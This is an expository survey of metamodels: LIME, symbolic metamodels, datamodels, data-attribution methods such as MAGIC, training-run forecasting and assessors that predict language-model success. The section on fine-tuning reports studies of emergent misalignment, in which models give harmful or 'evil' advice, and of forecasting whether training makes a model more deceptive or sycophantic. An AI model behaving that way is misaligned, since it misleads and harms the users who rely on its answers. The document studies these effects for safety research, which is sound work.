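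Some researchers have replaced LIME's linear formula with more flexible models, though these usually give longer explanations. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses tree-based models, and *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) reports significantly lower local errors than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested. In the irrigation example, adding the product *wr* to the formula would eliminate the error.

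### Turning a trained model into a formula

In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019) look for one formula that approximates the original model over the whole range of inputs. They rescale every input to between 0 and 1, run the model at random points, and adjust the formula to minimise the average squared difference between its outputs and the model's.

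Nobody knows in advance whether the formula should contain, say, an exponential or a logarithm, so Alaa and van der Schaar build it from Meijer G-functions, a very general family that turns into most familiar functions at particular parameter values. Their program adds up one such function for each input and one for each product of two inputs, then gradually adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. If the result isn't the kind of formula the user asked for, the program searches nearby parameter values and, if that fails, uses a polynomial instead.

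Given the function e^(−3*x*) as a test, the program returned *x*^0.000004 · e^(−2.99*x*), which is nearly the same because the first factor is almost exactly 1. For a harder function, it found a formula with an R² of 0.999, but this contained a Bessel function of order 0.0003 with an imaginary argument, which few doctors could work with, though a physicist might.

Alaa and van der Schaar also fitted a model made of many decision trees to the records of 2,000 British breast-cancer patients and converted it into a formula. The tree model predicted five-year mortality with an AUC of 0.833, against 0.762 for PREDICT, the risk equation doctors most commonly use. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random one who survived.) They suggest that doctors could get the benefit of the tree model by using the formula. But they report no AUC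 for the formula, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement it keeps. The fitting also gives every combination of inputs equal weight, including combinations that hardly any patient has.

NeurIPS's 2019 summary of the reviews describes the work as valuable but lists the limited evaluation and the claim of interpretability as its main weaknesses. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) confirms the second concern, finding that training is very unlikely in practice to produce parameters that give a readable formula. It proposes combining simple functions, such as exponentials, from the start.

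### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thinks people shouldn't rely on readable metamodels for decisions such as parole. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. A readable model that matched the original everywhere could replace it, so if people still need the original, the readable model must be wrong somewhere. A model that agrees with the original 90% of the time gives a wrong explanation 10% of the time, and someone who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them.

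Rudin also argues that a metamodel can predict the right output from the wrong features. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether people will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race had an effect, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. She replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors that correlate with race, but use them in a nonlinear way that a linear model can't capture. She would call such metamodels "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

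She proposes building a readable model from the start instead. For predicting rearrest, she points to three rules based on age and past crimes that are as accurate as COMPAS. Her argument is strong for data in tables of meaningful features, where simple models often do as well as complex ones, but much weaker for text, where no readable model performs nearly as well as a large language model.

The main reply to her first argument is that a metamodel can be wrong for some inputs and still be good enough for a given use. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that a linear formula may fit badly even close to the input, but propose measuring the error and showing it to the user. Burger adds that no single error threshold works for every use, because the acceptable error depends on the application and its consequences.

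Suppose a bank uses a complex model to approve loans and gives its clerks a three-line version to tell customers their chances before they fill out a long application. If the short version matches the model on 970 of 1,000 recent applicants, it misleads about 3% of similar customers. That may be fine for a hint, because the full model still makes the decision, but it would not be fine for the official reason for refusing someone a loan.

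Rudin's second argument applies even when a simple model's error is low. In Burger's shuffling experiment, local models with almost the same error often differed in which feature mattered most, so their fidelity couldn't show which features the original model used. The wolf classifier is easier to check, because anyone who can run it can edit the snow out of a photo and see whether the answer changes. Outsiders usually can't run such a test on a proprietary program like COMPAS.

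## Predicting a model's behaviour from its training data

LIME, TREPAN and distillation all give the metamodel the same kind of input as the original model, such as an email or a patient's record. If the metamodel instead takes the training set as input, each run of the original model means training it in full. This is slow, so saving time is again a reason to build a metamodel.

### Datamodels

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a linear formula to one fixed test example, for instance a photo of a dog:

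1. Draw a random subset *S* of the training examples, such as half of them.
2. Train a network from scratch on that subset.
3. Run the network on the test photo and record its margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any wrong class. A positive margin means a right answer.
4. Repeat this for many subsets.
5. Use least-squares regression to predict the margin from which examples the subset contained.

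The result is a datamodel:

$$g(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i$$

Each training example has one coefficient *wᵢ*, which the datamodel adds whenever the example is in the subset. The datamodel uses no information about what the examples contain. In experimental design terms, each example is an input with two levels, in or out. Ilyas and colleagues present the method as surrogate modelling, and cite the 1989 paper in which Sacks, Welch and colleagues applied kriging to computer programs.

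The experiments used two collections of images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, and Functional Map of the World (FMoW) has satellite images of places such as ports and arenas, 21,404 of which were used for training. About four million networks were trained in total, each on 10% to 75% of one collection's training images. This was possible because a CIFAR-10 network took only 17 seconds to train on half the photos, so a machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 a day. Each network could also be run on every test image, so there was no need to train new networks for each one.

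With 50,000 coefficients, ordinary least squares fits much of the noise in the margins. Ilyas and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the sizes of the coefficients, which sets many of them to zero. Regression on 300,000 networks without the penalty gave worse predictions on new subsets than regression on 10,000 networks with it.

On new random subsets, the correlation between the predicted margin and the actual margin (averaged over 100 networks trained on the same subset) was above 0.99. This correlation pools many test images, so it is partly due to some images being easier than others. But the predictions also closely followed the actual margins for the individual images that the researchers plotted. A sum of fixed contributions can predict the result of training a neural network surprisingly well.

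### What the coefficients revealed

The training photos with the largest positive coefficients usually look like the test photo and have the same label, while those with the most negative coefficients often look like it but have a different label. Ilyas and colleagues showed people each CIFAR-10 test photo next to the ten training photos with the largest coefficients. For about 10% of the test photos, most of the people asked said that at least one of these training photos showed the same scene. A network can classify those test photos correctly by remembering the training set.

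The coefficients also show how few training examples a correct answer may depend on. For each of 300 test photos, the researchers removed the training photos with the largest coefficients and trained new networks. For about half of the test photos, removing around 200 of the 50,000 training photos was enough to make the networks wrong on average. For a fifth of them, removing fewer than 40 was enough, compared with more than 600 when the photos were chosen by the best alternative method.

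Removing chosen images is a harder test than drawing random subsets, because the resulting training sets are out of distribution for the datamodel. Ilyas and colleagues removed between 10 and 1,280 images, chosen in five ways. The predicted and actual changes in margin had a correlation of 0.96 for CIFAR-10 and 0.90 for FMoW.

### Three examples, two of them duplicates

Suppose the training set is three photos, A, B and C, and we train networks on each of its eight subsets. The table gives invented margins for two cases. In the first, each photo contributes separately to the margin. In the second, A and B are copies of the same photo.

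| Training photos | Margin, all different | Margin, A and B identical | Best linear prediction for the identical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| C | −3 | −3 | −2 |
| A, B | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, C | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Let *a*, *b* and *c* each be 1 if the subset includes the corresponding photo and 0 if it doesn't. When the photos are all different, the datamodel −1 + 3*a* + *b* − 2*c* is exact. We could have found it from the last four rows and used it to predict the other four.

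When A and B are identical, either one raises the margin by 4 and the second adds nothing. Least squares splits this effect between them and gives 2*a* + 2*b* − 2*c*, which is off by 1 on every subset. It predicts that removing A from the full set of three photos lowers the margin by 2, but the real margin stays the same because B is still there. Training more networks wouldn't fix these errors. As with the ball bearings, the formula needs an interaction term, and −1 + 4*a* + 4*b* − 4*ab* − 2*c* matches all eight margins.

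The size of the subsets affects how well a linear datamodel detects duplicates. A copy makes a difference only when all the other copies are missing. If there are *m* copies and each subset contains a share α of the data, least squares gives each copy roughly (1 − α)^(*m*−1) of their joint effect. With five copies, each gets about 6% of the effect when subsets contain half the data and 66% when they contain a tenth. This may be why Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted to the smaller subsets sometimes identified a group of near-duplicates that datamodels fitted to subsets of half the data missed.

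A datamodel can't simply include every product of two examples, because 50,000 examples form more than a billion pairs. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, divide the data into a few groups and use a sum of products instead:

$$g(z) = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_{j=1}^{d} \left(\alpha_{rj} + \beta_{rj} z_j\right)$$

Here *zⱼ* is 1 if the training set includes group *j*, and the α's and β's are numbers to fit. Two products are enough to represent two interchangeable groups, because *z*₁ + *z*₂ − *z*₁*z*₂ = 1 − (1 − *z*₁)(1 − *z*₂). With 24 groups and four products, there are 192 numbers to fit, while a table of every subset would have almost 17 million entries.

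Heidari and colleagues tested this on small networks that learned to chain three additions, where several groups of data taught the same addition. After 1,024 training runs, the linear datamodel's squared error on new subsets was 67% of the variation in the results, and their method's was 9%. They had designed this task to contain strong interactions. The improvement was smaller when they fine-tuned a language model with seven billion parameters on facts about sport and music, where R² rose from 0.58 to 0.67. On ordinary news classification, their estimates of how much each group mattered were about as accurate as a linear datamodel's. Methods that involve no retraining also perform worse on language models when the data is redundant, according to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026).

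### Replacing retraining with calculus

Nobody can train a large language model 300,000 times, so most later methods estimate the coefficients from one or a few trained networks. Give each training example an importance *uᵢ* that multiplies its effect during training, so that 1 is normal and 0 removes it. If *f*(*u*) is the trained network's output on the test example, then close to the normal training set

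$$f(u) \approx f(1, \dots, 1) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}(u_i - 1)$$

This is another linear datamodel. Its coefficients are derivatives, the sensitivities that Blanning wanted from metamodels in 1974. Subtracting the derivatives for some examples from the output predicts what the output would be without those examples. The derivatives are hard to calculate because each example affects the output through every later step of training.

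TRAK, published in 2023, avoids going back through training. According to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025), it treats the trained network's output as a linear function of its weights and calculates each example's influence on that simpler model. TRAK needs only a few trained networks, but its predictions are often poor.

The most accurate method at present is MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, base on the exact derivatives:

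1. Train the network once, saving enough information to reconstruct every step.
2. Calculate how the output on the test example depends on the final weights.
3. Go back one step. Calculate how much each example used in that step affected the output through it, and how the output depends on the weights before the step.
4. Continue to the start of training and add up each example's effects.

Researchers usually test such methods with the linear datamodeling score. They remove random sets of examples, retrain the network each time, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the retrained networks correctly by output. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of CIFAR-10, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the older methods about 0.25. When they removed 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters,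 MAGIC scored 0.97 and the older methods did no better than guessing.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, wrote their own version of MAGIC and got a similar result. On GPT-2, a small language model, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, MAGIC scored 0.98 and the best of three faster methods scored 0.39. They also fine-tuned a model on text about biosecurity, used MAGIC to find the 10% of word fragments that helped it most on a biosecurity test, and retrained it without them. Its loss on the test (a measure of how little probability a model gives to the correct text) rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after removing a random 10%. This shows that MAGIC found text that mattered, but not whether it predicted the size of the effect.

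Part of MAGIC's lead may come from what the tests measure. Training involves chance, such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Datamodels and TRAK predict the average result over this randomness, while MAGIC holds it fixed and predicts how one particular network would have turned out. Ilyas and Engstrom tested all the methods on predicting a particular network. A developer who wants the average can run MAGIC for several random starts and average the predictions.

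MAGIC also becomes less accurate as the changes to the data grow, because a linear approximation is only good close to the original training set. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports that MAGIC's score in a CIFAR-10 test fell from 0.91 with 1% of the photos removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. MAGIC also requires smooth training, in which a small change in importance changes the derivatives only a little. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, so developers have to modify them first.

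The computing MAGIC needs grows with the number of test examples. Each one takes three to five times as much computing as training the network, so 10,000 test photos would take as much as 30,000 to 50,000 trainings. Chen and colleagues reduce this by running backward passes through training for weighted combinations of test examples, then using the results to estimate each example's derivatives. Their predictions are much less accurate, however. With 50 backward passes for 500 test examples, they scored 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on a language model, compared with 0.91 and 0.995 for full MAGIC.

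### Do small models predict the effect of data on large ones?

Developers often try a choice of training data on a small model and assume that it will affect a large one in the same way. Khaddaj and colleagues tested this assumption with ten training sets, including Wikipedia and several filtered collections of web text. They trained language models of various sizes on each set and compared the models' losses on six test sets.

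Models with 57 million parameters, using 1/175 of the compute, generally predicted well which training sets would give models with 760 million parameters a low loss. On some tests, the small models' answers were no better than random guesses, but their losses still rose and fell with those of the large models. The smallest models, with 40 million parameters and 1/370 of the compute, were less reliable. Their losses rose and fell closely with the large models' on four of the test sets, but not on the question-answering sets SQuAD and TriviaQA.

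How large the small models need to be also depends on their use. When Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to select training data for a large one, the benefit began to shrink once the small models used about a quarter of the large one's computing. In an image experiment with TRAK, networks a thousand times smaller than the largest one had almost the same linear datamodeling score (0.19 versus 0.21), but both scores are low.

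These results are good evidence that small models can help compare sources of data. They come from only ten training sets, though, and 760 million parameters is very small for a language model in 2026. The experiments also measured loss and couldn't detect behaviour that appears only in much larger models.

### Predicting the effect of fine-tuning

A datamodel can't predict the effect of an example outside its pool, because it only has coefficients for the examples in the pool. A language model can read new examples, so researchers have tried using one to predict how a model will behave after fine-tuning on them.

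Fine-tuning can have worrying effects that spread far beyond the training examples. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes one such effect, emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on code with security flaws can make it behave badly in conversations unrelated to code. The paper argues that this generalisation is to be expected from the training data, which suggests that a good enough reader of that data could predict it.

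A simple way to try is to put some of the fine-tuning examples in the prompt of the original model and ask it a new question. This works badly for emergent misalignment, which appears after fine-tuning but not when the same examples are only in the prompt. Researchers in the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company Anthropic, therefore trained a model to close the gap:

1. Take examples of bad advice from one domain, such as careers, and a question from another, such as how much money to invest.
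2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the career examples and record its answer to the investment question. It might recommend putting everything into the stock market.
3. Show the original model some of the career examples and the investment question, and train it to give the copy's answer.

The researchers split 100 domains of advice into two halves. They trained the model on the 2,500 pairs with both domains in the first half and tested it on pairs with at least one new domain. Another language model graded each answer from 0 to 100 for how evil it was, and the error was the difference between the grades of the predicted answers and the grades of the fine-tuned copies' answers.

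With a four-billion-parameter model, the method had lower error than the untrained model with examples in its prompt. It also beat two baselines made from the fine-tuned copies' real answers, one that ignored the examples' domain and one that ignored the question's domain.

For models with half a billion parameters, the baseline that ignored the training domain was almost perfect and beat the method, because the copies answered much the same way whichever domain they had been fine-tuned on. This left little for a predictor to learn, so the negative result is weak evidence about whether the method works on small models in general.

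Predicting that bad career advice leads to bad financial advice isn't very impressive, because a person could do it too. The researchers next used trivial preferences, and a model with 14 billion parameters did well. But these links, such as the one between wanting to be an artist and handling stress with creative activities, were also fairly easy to guess. They then looked for cases that would surprise a person, including nine from a published study of strange generalisation. None of the surprising effects appeared in models of up to 14 billion parameters, perhaps because the original experiments used much larger ones. Without such cases, the researchers couldn't test whether the method predicts anything a person would miss.

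*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests whether an AI system can read a fine-tuning dataset and estimate the probability that training on it will make a given model noticeably more deceptive, more sycophantic or worse in some other way. The system's forecasts were well above chance, and better than those of a model fine-tuned for the task and of a simple forecaster that could see how weaker models had behaved after fine-tuning on the same data. The paper concludes that the forecasts aren't yet reliable enough to use for choosing training data.

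### Forecasting a training run

Developers also want to know early whether a training run is worth finishing. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real runs to test how well language models can forecast them. The language model is given the first 20% of a run's curve, along with the run's settings, a description and parts of its code, and predicts the curve at eight later points. The curve usually shows the loss, but for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, it mostly shows the average reward.

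The simplest baseline repeats the last value seen. Zhao and colleagues calculate a forecast's skill by dividing its average error by this baseline's average error and subtracting the result from 1. If the forecast is off by 0.05 on average and the baseline by 0.20, the skill is 0.75. A forecast with a skill of 0 is no more accurate than the baseline, and one with a negative skill is less accurate.

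The table compares the best of 11 language models with the best program that only extrapolates the curve:

| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs shared online by the public | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On smooth loss curves, the language models were only slightly better than a curve fitter that had no information about the experiment. Their lead was larger on noisy reward curves, and about a third of it came from reading the description and code. NCPL, a predictor trained on the numerical settings of past runs, did worse than the curve fitter, with a skill of 0.43 on pre-training and −0.04 on fine-tuning. The public runs were hard for every method to predict, largely because their owners recorded few points.

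No method reliably predicted which runs would fail. At 2% of the planned training before a failure, the best language models distinguished failing runs from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.73. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, the best forecaster, a set of decision trees that used statistics of the curve, caught 41% of the failures.

Giving the models related runs helped more than letting them run code and search the literature, which mostly made little difference. When Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, the complete curves of the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726, its error fell by 39%. With a database of only 17 runs, the error fell by about 10%. A model with nine billion parameters, trained on past runs, matched the best language model on loss curves, but on reinforcement learning it did worse than repeating the last value.

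The researchers also tested whether language models can predict the effect of a change before it shows in the curve. They trained 72 small language models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network after the first 20% of training. Given descriptions of two runs that differed only in this change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the one that would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Picking the run with the lower loss at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the actual rise was 0.116. All 36 pairs test the same change, so the result doesn't show how often the two models would be right about other changes.

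Forecasts like these can already save computing in some cases. Zhao and colleagues replayed ten groups of pre-training runs. GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run in each group to continue, and the rest were stopped 20% of the way through. The chosen runs ended very close to the best in their groups. A developer who simply continued the runs that were ahead at that point would have had to finish a quarter to a half of the runs to do as well. On fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices were no better than continuing the runs that were ahead.

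## Predicting from the question alone whether a language model will succeed

A language model's final training loss describes its average performance, but users want to know whether it will get a particular question right, and they are bad at guessing. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which people predicted GPT-4's successes only slightly better than chance.

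An assessor is a metamodel that makes this prediction from the question alone. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on several thousand questions with known answers.
2. Mark each of its answers right (1) or wrong (0).
3. Turn each question into a list of numbers, for instance by counting its words.
4. Train a classifier to predict the mark from the numbers.

Given a new question, the classifier outputs the probability that the language model will succeed. This requires neither knowing the correct answer nor running the language model, so users can avoid spending computation on answers that would probably be wrong. A persuasive wrong answer can't affect the prediction, because the classifier never receives the language model's answer.

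### Calibration and discrimination

An assessor is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the model succeeds. For example, the model should get about 80% of the questions rated at 80% right. An assessor discriminates well if it gives higher probabilities to the questions the model gets right than to those it gets wrong. It can do one without the other. Suppose a language model gets six of ten questions right, and two assessors made these predictions:

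| | Assessor A | Assessor B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for each of the six successes | 60% | 90% |
| Probability for each of the four failures | 60% | 80% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The calibration error is the gap between the predicted probability and the share of successes in each group of questions with similar predictions, averaged over all the questions. For B, this is (6 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.8)/10 = 0.38. The AUC measures discrimination, here how often a success gets a higher probability than a failure, with ties counting half. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the mark, so lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination.

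Predictor A is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every question the same probability of success, so it can't help anyone choose which answers to trust. Predictor B gives 90% to questions the model will get right and 80% to questions it will get wrong, so it ranks them perfectly but is far too optimistic about the failures. With enough graded questions, an analyst could correct B by replacing 90% with a number near 100% and 80% with a number near zero. A similar correction wouldn't help A, because every question would still get the same number.

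### Rating what a question demands

An assessor is most useful if it also works on new kinds of question. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates each question on 18 demands that people can read, using scoring rules with levels from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven demands are abilities such as logical reasoning, five are fields of knowledge, and the other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need for it. The time needed matters separately because a question with ten easy sums gives more chances for a mistake than a question with one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

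GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, or standard test sets. For example, one type of question asks where a girl will look for her marble after someone has moved it without her seeing. It might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. On a sample of questions, GPT-4o's ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on these questions and trained a separate assessor for each model. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees grown on different random samples of the data. They compared this approach with two assessors that used the text of the question. One was a random forest that used the average of the word embeddings in the question. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar uses. The other was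 a Llama model with eight billion parameters, fine-tuned to predict success.

The table gives the AUC, with the calibration error in brackets. The figures are averages over the 15 language models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

| Test questions | Ratings | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| From new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
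| From new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

On familiar tasks, the ratings distinguished successes from failures as well as the fine-tuned assessor did, and were better calibrated. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the random forest took four seconds per language model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned assessor. All three methods did worse on new benchmarks, but the ratings held up best, and word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing.

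Ratings may carry over better because an assessor trained on raw text can learn links that hold only in one benchmark. For example, if a language model fails a chemistry benchmark because the questions require long calculations, the assessor may link failure to chemical names and then wrongly predict failure on new, easy chemistry questions. An assessor trained on ratings can link the failures to quantitative reasoning, which means the same thing in any benchmark. It also works with only 19 numbers, so it has fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

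The comparison doesn't show that readability itself helps. GPT-4o had to interpret each question to rate it, while averaged word embeddings ignore even word order. The advantage over the fine-tuned model also nearly disappeared for OpenAI's o1, the strongest language model in the study. On new benchmarks, the AUC for predicting o1's success was 0.710 with ratings and 0.704 with the fine-tuned model. Zhou and colleagues mainly blame the training questions, few of which were very hard and which left many combinations of demands uncovered.

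### How many questions can a model safely take?

Suppose a company lets a language model answer only the questions whose predicted probability of success is above some threshold, and sends the rest to its staff. It wants at most 5% of the model's answers to be wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues measure how useful an assessor would be for making these predictions. They find the lowest threshold that keeps errors within the limit, then calculate the share of questions the model may still answer.

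By this measure, a weaker model can be the better choice. Suppose the company has 1,000 questions and two models:

- **Model A** gets 800 right, but its assessor gives every question 80%.
- **Model B** gets 700 right. Its assessor gives 98% to 600 questions, of which the model gets 588 right, and 28% to the other 400, of which it gets 112 right.

| Limit on errors | Questions A may answer | Questions B may answer |
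|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 600 |
| 5% | 0 | 600 |

If the company can tolerate errors in 20% of the answers, A is better because it can answer every question. If the limit is 5%, the company can't use A because nobody can predict which of its answers will be wrong. B can still answer 600 questions, with an error rate of 2%.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models. For each one, they built 12 assessors, 492 in total, by combining each of four text representations (three kinds of embeddings, and counts of short sequences) with each of three classifiers (two versions of logistic regression, and one that combines many decision trees). They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and tested them on another part.

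Most of the assessors were only slightly better than guessing, and the best had an AUC of about 0.7. With an error limit of 20%, the best pairs of assessor and language model could accept a good share of the questions, but this was fairly easy because the most accurate language model already got 75% right. The share fell sharply at a limit of 10% and was close to zero for every pair below 5%. The best pairs at one limit weren't always the best at another. On a second benchmark, which the assessors had not trained on, the results were worse and different pairs did best.

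These AUCs are much lower than the 0.84 that Zhou and colleagues report for familiar tasks, but the studies aren't directly comparable. They mixed 20 benchmarks that differ widely in difficulty, so an assessor could get a fairly high AUC just by recognising which benchmark a question came from. Within a single benchmark, an assessor has to pick out the hard questions from similar ones.

### Routing questions between models

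The company could also send the rejected questions to another language model. A router is a program that chooses a model for each question, usually by weighing answer quality against cost or speed. If each model has its own assessor, the router can calculate which model is worth most for a given question.

Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents, a small model costs 1 cent per question and a large one costs 10 cents. On an easy question, the small model has a 90% chance of being right and the large one 95%. The expected gain is 0.9 × 50 − 1 = 44 cents for the small model and 0.95 × 50 − 10 = 37.5 cents for the large one, so the router picks the small model. On a harder question, with chances of 30% and 80%, the expected gains are 14 and 30 cents, so the router picks the large model.

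The router compares probabilities from different assessors, so those probabilities must be calibrated. If the small model's assessor ranks questions perfectly but always overstates the chance of success by 40 percentage points, the router will give the small model harder questions than it should.

Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that many routers learn directly which model to choose, without estimating probabilities. That may be enough when every question has to go to some model, but estimating a separate probability of success for each model also shows when none of them is likely to succeed. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which small language models predicted the failures of larger ones. On some tasks, this almost halved both the errors and the amount of computing.

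### Predicting the size of an error

When the original model outputs a number, such as a household's electricity use, the user may care how large the error is. It seems natural to train the assessor on the same measure of error that the user cares about. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2025), in *What should an AI assessor optimise for?*, found that another measure often works better. For an error *e*, they define the logistic error as

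$$L = \frac{2}{1 + \exp(-B|e|)} - 1, \qquad B = \frac{\ln 3}{\text{average } |e|}$$

It grows with the error but never exceeds 1, whereas the squared error has no limit:

| Error, as a multiple of the average | Squared error, in the same units | Logistic error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.00 |

The researchers trained one assessor to predict squared errors directly and another to predict logistic errors, then converted the second assessor's predictions into squared errors. They compared how well each ranked the actual errors. When the assessors were boosted decision trees, the logistic version won on eight more datasets than it lost, out of ten. One possible reason is that the largest errors are mostly due to chance, which no assessor could predict, and squaring gives them enormous weight.

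For models that output probabilities, the best measure to train on was usually the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, even when the user cared about a different score. All the original models in these experiments were decision trees or combinations of them, trained on tabular data, so the results may not hold for language models. Predictions can rank well but be poorly calibrated. Converting an average logistic error back doesn't give the average squared error, so a user who needs the actual size of the errors would need to recalibrate the predictions.

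### Asking a language model about another AI system

A newly released system has no graded answers to train an assessor on. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) instead ask a language model how good the system is. They developed the method for a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, in which programs predict an AI system's answers before and after seeing some of them graded.

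Their program gives Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, the system's name, a few public facts about it and up to eight sample questions. Claude estimates the share *q* of the benchmark that the system will get right. The program moves this estimate towards one half, to *m* = 0.5 + 0.75(*q* − 0.5), and then counts it as four graded answers. After *n* real answers with *k* of them right, the prediction is

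$$p = \frac{k + 4m}{n + 4}$$

If Claude's estimate is 0.9, *m* is 0.8. If the system then gets only one of its first three questions right, the prediction falls to (1 + 3.2)/7 = 0.6.

The researchers tested Claude's estimates on 400 system-benchmark pairs that they had not used in development. The estimates had a typical error of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for always guessing one half, and were about as accurate as an estimate from eight graded answers. On the competition's own benchmarks, they were only about as accurate as an estimate from four graded answers, with an uncertainty range of zero to ten answers.

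Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon could each pick the better of two systems 77% to 80% of the time. Always picking the newer system was right 64% of the time. Nearly all of Claude's accuracy came from seeing the system's name, and some of it may depend on published results in its training data. On eight benchmarks released after that data ended, Claude was right only two percentage points more often than always picking the newer system, a difference that could be chance.

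The language models were much worse at judging individual questions. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's estimates explained 69% to 91% of the differences between systems, but its difficulty ratings explained only 7% to 42% of the differences between questions. So a current language model may be able to predict which of two systems is better, but not which questions either will get wrong.

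Having the original model read the question without answering it provides more information for the prediction. *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight* (Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi, 2025) measures how improbable each word of a sentence is according to the model. The paper tests the method on figurative language, for instance whether "Washington" means the city or the US government. Classifiers trained on the pattern of these word-by-word values detected failures better on all five datasets than classifiers that used only the sentence's average likelihood. Other classifiers use the model's activations from reading the question.

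### Tasks with many steps

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as editing files and running tests, through a program called a scaffold. Running one is expensive. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, report that a single evaluation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, costs about $350 to $500. They predict success with a formula from educational testing:

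$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta - \beta))}$$

Here θ is the agent's ability and β is the task's difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success, and one whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Ge and colleagues estimate both numbers from past results, then train a linear model to predict the difficulty of new tasks from their descriptions. They also split ability into one part for the language model and one for the scaffold, so they can predict results for new combinations of model and scaffold.

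On new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.79 when a language model rated only the problem statement. It rose to 0.85 when the ratings also covered the existing code, the tests and a correct solution. An unsolved problem has no known solution to include, but the AUC was still 0.83 without one. On GSO, where agents try to make programs faster, removing the solution lowered the AUC more, from 0.77 to 0.73.

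These AUCs overstate the quality of the difficulty estimates because they pool the results of many agents. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so knowing the agents' abilities is enough for a fairly high AUC. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.715 on data from 17 agent benchmarks when every task is given the same difficulty, and 0.806 when each task is given the average difficulty of its benchmark. Ge and colleagues' baseline, which ignores differences between tasks, had an AUC of 0.72 on SWE-bench Verified, so their 0.85 should be compared with that.

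Krsteski and Meyer measured how well their predictor ranked tasks within a benchmark by difficulty. Its inputs included the length of the task description and how uncertain small language models were when predicting each word of a text that reasons about the task. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty was 0.40 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark, and 0.23 when the benchmark was new to the predictor. The predictor may be good enough to sort candidate tasks for an existing benchmark, but it is too weak to rely on for a single task.

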